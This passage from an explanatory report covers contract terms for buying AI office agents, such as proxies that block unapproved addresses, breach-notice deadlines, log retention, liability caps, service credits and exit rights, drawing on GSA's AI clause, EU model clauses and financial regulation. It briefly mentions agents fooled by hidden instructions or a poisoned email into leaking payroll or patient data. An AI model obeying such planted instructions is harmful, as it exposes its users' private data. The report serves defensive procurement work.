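A small vendor can't make OpenAI or Anthropic guarantee that a model will refuse hidden instructions. A better compromise for leaks is a promise that the vendor's own proxy will block unapproved addresses whichever model it uses, which the vendor can make without the model supplier's consent. For duties it can't pass on, the vendor should name the supplier and the missing promise so that the customer can decide whether to let that supplier handle its data.

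### Notice of incidents

A customer that controls personal data usually has its own legal deadline for reporting a breach. GSA gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of its clause. That is too long for a private contract covering sensitive data, because someone with a stolen password can do a lot of damage in three days. It would be better to require a brief first notice within 24 hours and the details later.

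The contract could start the notice period when the vendor has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone obtained this customer's data. The vendor will probably want the period to start when it confirms a breach, but it may never confirm a leak that left little trace. The contract could also state that giving notice isn't an admission of fault.

The customer also needs records to investigate leaks. GSA's clause requires a summary, available through a documented interface, of the agent's actions and the sources it retrieved, as far as the system records them. Zava suggests pulling one such summary during the pilot to see what is missing. The contract should specify how long the vendor keeps these records. A reasonable minimum is 90 days, because a customer may learn of a leak only when a researcher publishes it.

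Vendors of installed products must now report exploited flaws to EU authorities. The consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) recommends a contract term that also requires the vendor to notify its customers promptly. It adds that customers can compare what a vendor tells them with the European Vulnerability Database, where some of these flaws should eventually appear.

### Liability, service credits and leaving

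Liability terms can make the vendor bear a larger share of customers' losses, which in the release model gives it a reason to wait for a fix. Suppose the clerk's company pays €24,000 a year for its office assistant, and a payroll leak would cost the company €600,000. Vendors often cap their liability at a year's fees. Under that cap, the vendor would bear 4% of the loss, below the 17% at which waiting became the better choice in the earlier example. A separate cap of €150,000 for data leaks would raise its share to 25%, above that threshold.

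However, one customer's contract hardly changes the vendor's decision. If that customer accounts for 1% of the expected losses across all the vendor's customers, its higher cap raises the vendor's share of total losses from 4% to about 4.2%. Customers accounting for 62% of the losses would need the same cap before the vendor's share passed 17%. With unlimited liability, customers accounting for about 14% would be enough, but few vendors would agree to that and a start-up couldn't pay.

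Service credits refund part of the fee when a service falls short. They suit outages, where the customer's loss grows with each hour. A 10% credit on the company's monthly fee of €2,000 is only €200, which is trivial compared with a payroll leak, but a larger credit can give the vendor a reason to finish a slow repair. For example, the fee could fall by 10% from the repair deadline until the vendor finishes the repair, or by 50% if the exit is still open. If the customer got a credit only while the feature was off, the vendor would save money by leaving the exit open.

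For a small customer, the right to leave may be worth more than a claim for damages, because leaving doesn't require proving a loss or paying for a lawsuit. The contract could let the customer leave without penalty, with a refund of prepaid fees, if the vendor misses the containment deadline. Vendors usually want a chance to fix the problem first. The June draft of GSA's clause required written notice and time to correct the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Such a delay is reasonable when a test report is late, but if the agent can still leak payroll data, the customer should be able to suspend the service and stop paying at once, even if the contract ends later. GSA's final clause lets the government suspend its use of the model at any time.

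When a customer leaves, the vendor should return the customer's data and delete every copy. GSA's list of what to delete is worth borrowing because it includes caches, backups and the weights of any model trained on the customer's data, as well as the uploaded files. GSA also requires written documentation of the deletion, though the customer can seldom check that everything was deleted.

### Public-sector templates

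Few of these terms are completely new, and a buyer can take much of the wording from existing documents.

| Document | Status | Followed by | Most useful term against leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model contractual clauses for AI | Working document from February 2025, voluntary | Public bodies that choose it | Testing in the buyer's own environment |
| GSA's AI clause | In force since 19 October 2026, formal rulemaking to follow | Contractors supplying AI through GSA contracts | Tests of the product as deployed |
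| Memorandum M-25-22 | Issued in April 2025 | US federal agencies | Continued testing after purchase |
| Article 30 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding since 17 January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Audit rights for important functions |
| US interagency guidance on third parties | Issued in June 2023, not binding | Banks | Right to audit and require remediation |
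| New York's cybersecurity regulation and 2025 guidance | Regulation binding, guidance not | Financial firms licensed in New York | Incident notice and limits on data use |

The EU clauses require a supplier to take corrective action "immediately" if it has reason to think the system no longer complies. They don't distinguish switching off an exit from repairing it. Unlike a limit of 30 or 90 days, "immediately" also lets a supplier argue about how long a difficult repair may take, so buyers should attach a schedule of deadlines. The clauses leave the specific security measures to an annex, where the buyer can list the exits that must stay closed to payroll and health records. If the annex is vague, the supplier promises only an "appropriate" level of security.

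In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells criticises the 2025 update as minor and finds that its commentary does little to explain how to put the clauses into practice. For example, a small town council may not know what to write in the blank annex. In May 2026, the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies still listed the lighter version, *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), as a working document from February 2025.

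Private companies can use the templates too. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* treats them as a library from which a company can pick the clauses that match its risks. That is better than copying the whole document. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* warns that even the lighter version may be too much for many uses, such as writing marketing text that staff will review.

GSA's clause is the stronger template because it already binds contractors. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause covers agents, chatbots and office tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause also overrides the contractor's terms of service where they conflict. But it mainly protects government data and controls changes to the language model. Zava describes several periods for notice and testing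 but no deadline for repairing a leak, so a buyer who copies the clause should add one.

Memorandum M-25-22, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, instructs agencies to negotiate certain terms but doesn't supply a finished clause. These terms cover testing and monitoring after purchase, notice before the vendor adds new AI features, and moving data to another supplier. The memorandum also bars vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. The law firm Bradley (2026) sees GSA's clause as a sign of where federal buying is heading, since the memorandum directs all agencies to adopt similar requirements. GSA's clause is a better model for buying an office assistant because it expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, while the memorandum's definition of an AI system leaves out common commercial products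 with AI built in, such as word processors.

### Rules for financial firms

Article 30 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act lists what an EU financial firm's contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Every contract needs terms on protecting data, on returning it when the contract ends, and on termination. The supplier must also help with an incident free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. This term is worth copying because a customer investigating a leak needs logs and engineers that only the vendor has.

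The contract must include more terms if the service supports a "critical or important function". It must give the firm and its regulators rights of access, inspection and audit, require notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and provide a transition period for moving to another supplier. The supplier must also cooperate if the firm has to carry out threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. An agent that processes insurance claims may well support such a function, but one that summarises price lists probably doesn't, even if it can read the payroll file. A bank should therefore ask for the extra terms whenever an agent can reach highly sensitive data.

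In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third parties in 2023. It suggests that banks negotiate the right to audit suppliers and require them to fix problems, along with terms on subcontractors, liability and termination. The guidance isn't specific to AI and sets no deadline for repairs. A separate rule requires suppliers to notify banks of security incidents that seriously disrupt a service for four hours or more, or are likely to. An agent can leak thousands of records without disrupting the service, so the bank needs a contract term that requires notice of leaks as well.

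The New York State Department of Financial Services requires the firms it regulates to have a policy on third-party suppliers that covers subjects such as access controls, encryption and notice of incidents. In its October 2025 guidance, the department also recommends contract terms on subcontractors and on where suppliers keep data, and suggests that firms consider whether a supplier may use their data to train AI. Firms must report certain incidents, including some at suppliers, to the department within 72 hours.

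Financial firms can use these rules in negotiations, because a vendor that refuses audit rights for an important function can't lawfully supply that function to an EU bank. An EU clinic can point to the GDPR, under which its contract with a vendor that processes patient data on its behalf must allow audits and inspections. But the GDPR doesn't require the other terms on the longer list, such as a transition period.

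### When the vendor won't negotiate

Most small buyers can only accept or decline the vendor's standard terms. According to the newsletter secureagentics, the large model providers usually warn that a model may be wrong or that someone may manipulate it, and leave the customer to judge its output. The newsletter adds that Anthropic's customers also agree to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their use of that output. Its author met a chief executive who had assumed that the model provider would be responsible if the model went wrong.

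A small buyer can still get written commitments from a vendor. Suppose the clinic's vendor refuses to change its contract for a customer with only twelve users. The clinic instead asks the vendor to attach its answers about leaks, default settings and web access to the order form, because standard terms often state that the written contract is the entire agreement, which can make earlier emails worthless. The vendor agrees, since it has already given the answers. The clinic also chooses to pay monthly, even though a yearly plan is cheaper, so that it can leave quickly if the web-access switch stops working after an update.

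The US banking guidance similarly advises banks with little negotiating power to understand the limits of the contract they are offered and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they can look for another supplier or do the work themselves. A buyer can also reduce its risk without the vendor's agreement by giving the agent less data.

Even a buyer with more power should avoid promises that nobody can test. A court couldn't easily measure "industry-leading protection against prompt injection." A promised leak rate below 0.1% is precise, but a clinic can't run the thousands of trials needed to check it. "The agent can't open any address outside the customer's list" is much better, because the clinic can ask the agent to open an unlisted address on the clinic's own server and check whether a request arrives. If the vendor can offer only a rate, it should promise to run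 specified tests and share the results.

Qualifying words such as "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" also weaken a promise. Even the US government, one of the world's largest buyers, accepted them in several places. Private buyers will often have to accept them for things that depend on another company, but should resist them for the settings and proxy that the vendor controls.

### The case against open-ended guarantees

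Vendors are right to refuse to promise that no attack will ever leak data. Nobody knows how to build a language model that can't be fooled, so the promise would amount to insurance. This insurance would be hard to provide because insurers rely on most customers not having losses at the same time. One poisoned email that works on an agent could reach a thousand customers in a day, and if each lost €600,000, the vendor would owe €600 million. A careful vendor would have to charge much more or refuse to sell, so the vendors still willing to sign might be those that didn't expect to be able to pay.

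The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies selling to the government, made a related argument about GSA's drafts, warning that unnecessarily burdensome terms could drive suppliers away and leave the government less secure. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked GSA for a phased timetable and objected to passing duties down to the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Both groups have an interest in lighter terms, but a developer that publishes a model for free may not know that a government contractor is using it.

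GSA met some of these objections. It narrowed subcontractors' duties and limited what a contractor terminated for cause must pay towards shutting a system down to 25% of the affected order. Will (2026) collected reactions to the result in *‘Hallelujah’*. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought several parts could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the clause a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The clause has been in force for less than two months, so it's too early to tell whether suppliers will leave.

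A good compromise is to make the vendor's liability depend on what it knew. The ordinary cap would apply if an attacker used a method nobody had reported, and the higher cap would apply if data leaked through an exit that the vendor knew about and hadn't contained by the deadline. The vendor can then limit its exposure by acting on reports, and the customer is better protected against the leaks that the vendor could most easily have prevented. An exit should count as known from the day a report of it arrives, so that the vendor can't avoid the higher cap by ignoring reports.

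### Buying as a group

Buyers that can't negotiate alone can negotiate together. The US banking guidance mentions this as an option for banks. Hospitals, universities and town councils could adopt the same definition of a security defect and the same deadlines, and make them a condition of buying. A vendor that would refuse to negotiate with one clinic may accept a single set of terms for 200 clinics, because its lawyers have to read the terms only once.

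Groups of buyers can also improve the contract terms. Lawyers drafted the EU's model clauses and networks of public buyers reviewed them, according to Living-in.EU's *AI Procurement Clauses*. A group of buyers could similarly improve the security annex by writing and publishing a standard list of leak routes to close for each kind of data.

Public purchasers also have the advantage of being able to state their terms in the call for bids. Each vendor then decides whether to compete on those terms, and none loses the sale to a rival that offered weaker ones. Central purchasing puts more pressure on vendors. *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GSA reached a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that gives federal agencies discounted access to ChatGPT models. Negotiators for a central purchaser can ask for faster repairs as well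 as lower prices, though they may have to give up some of the discount to get them. For agents that handle sensitive data, faster repairs will often be worth the smaller discount, because the harm a leak does to the agency and the people in its files far exceeds what the price list shows.

Sharing the cost of testing may help small buyers most. The Digital Operational Resilience Act allows several financial firms to take part in a pooled test of a shared supplier when separate tests could disrupt the supplier's other customers. Clinics could make a similar arrangement by contract. If a thorough test of an email agent costs €20,000, a clinic with twelve staff is unlikely to pay for it, but 40 clinics could split the cost at €500 each. The tester would check the settings they all planned to use, and each clinic would then only have to confirm that its own copy used the same settings.
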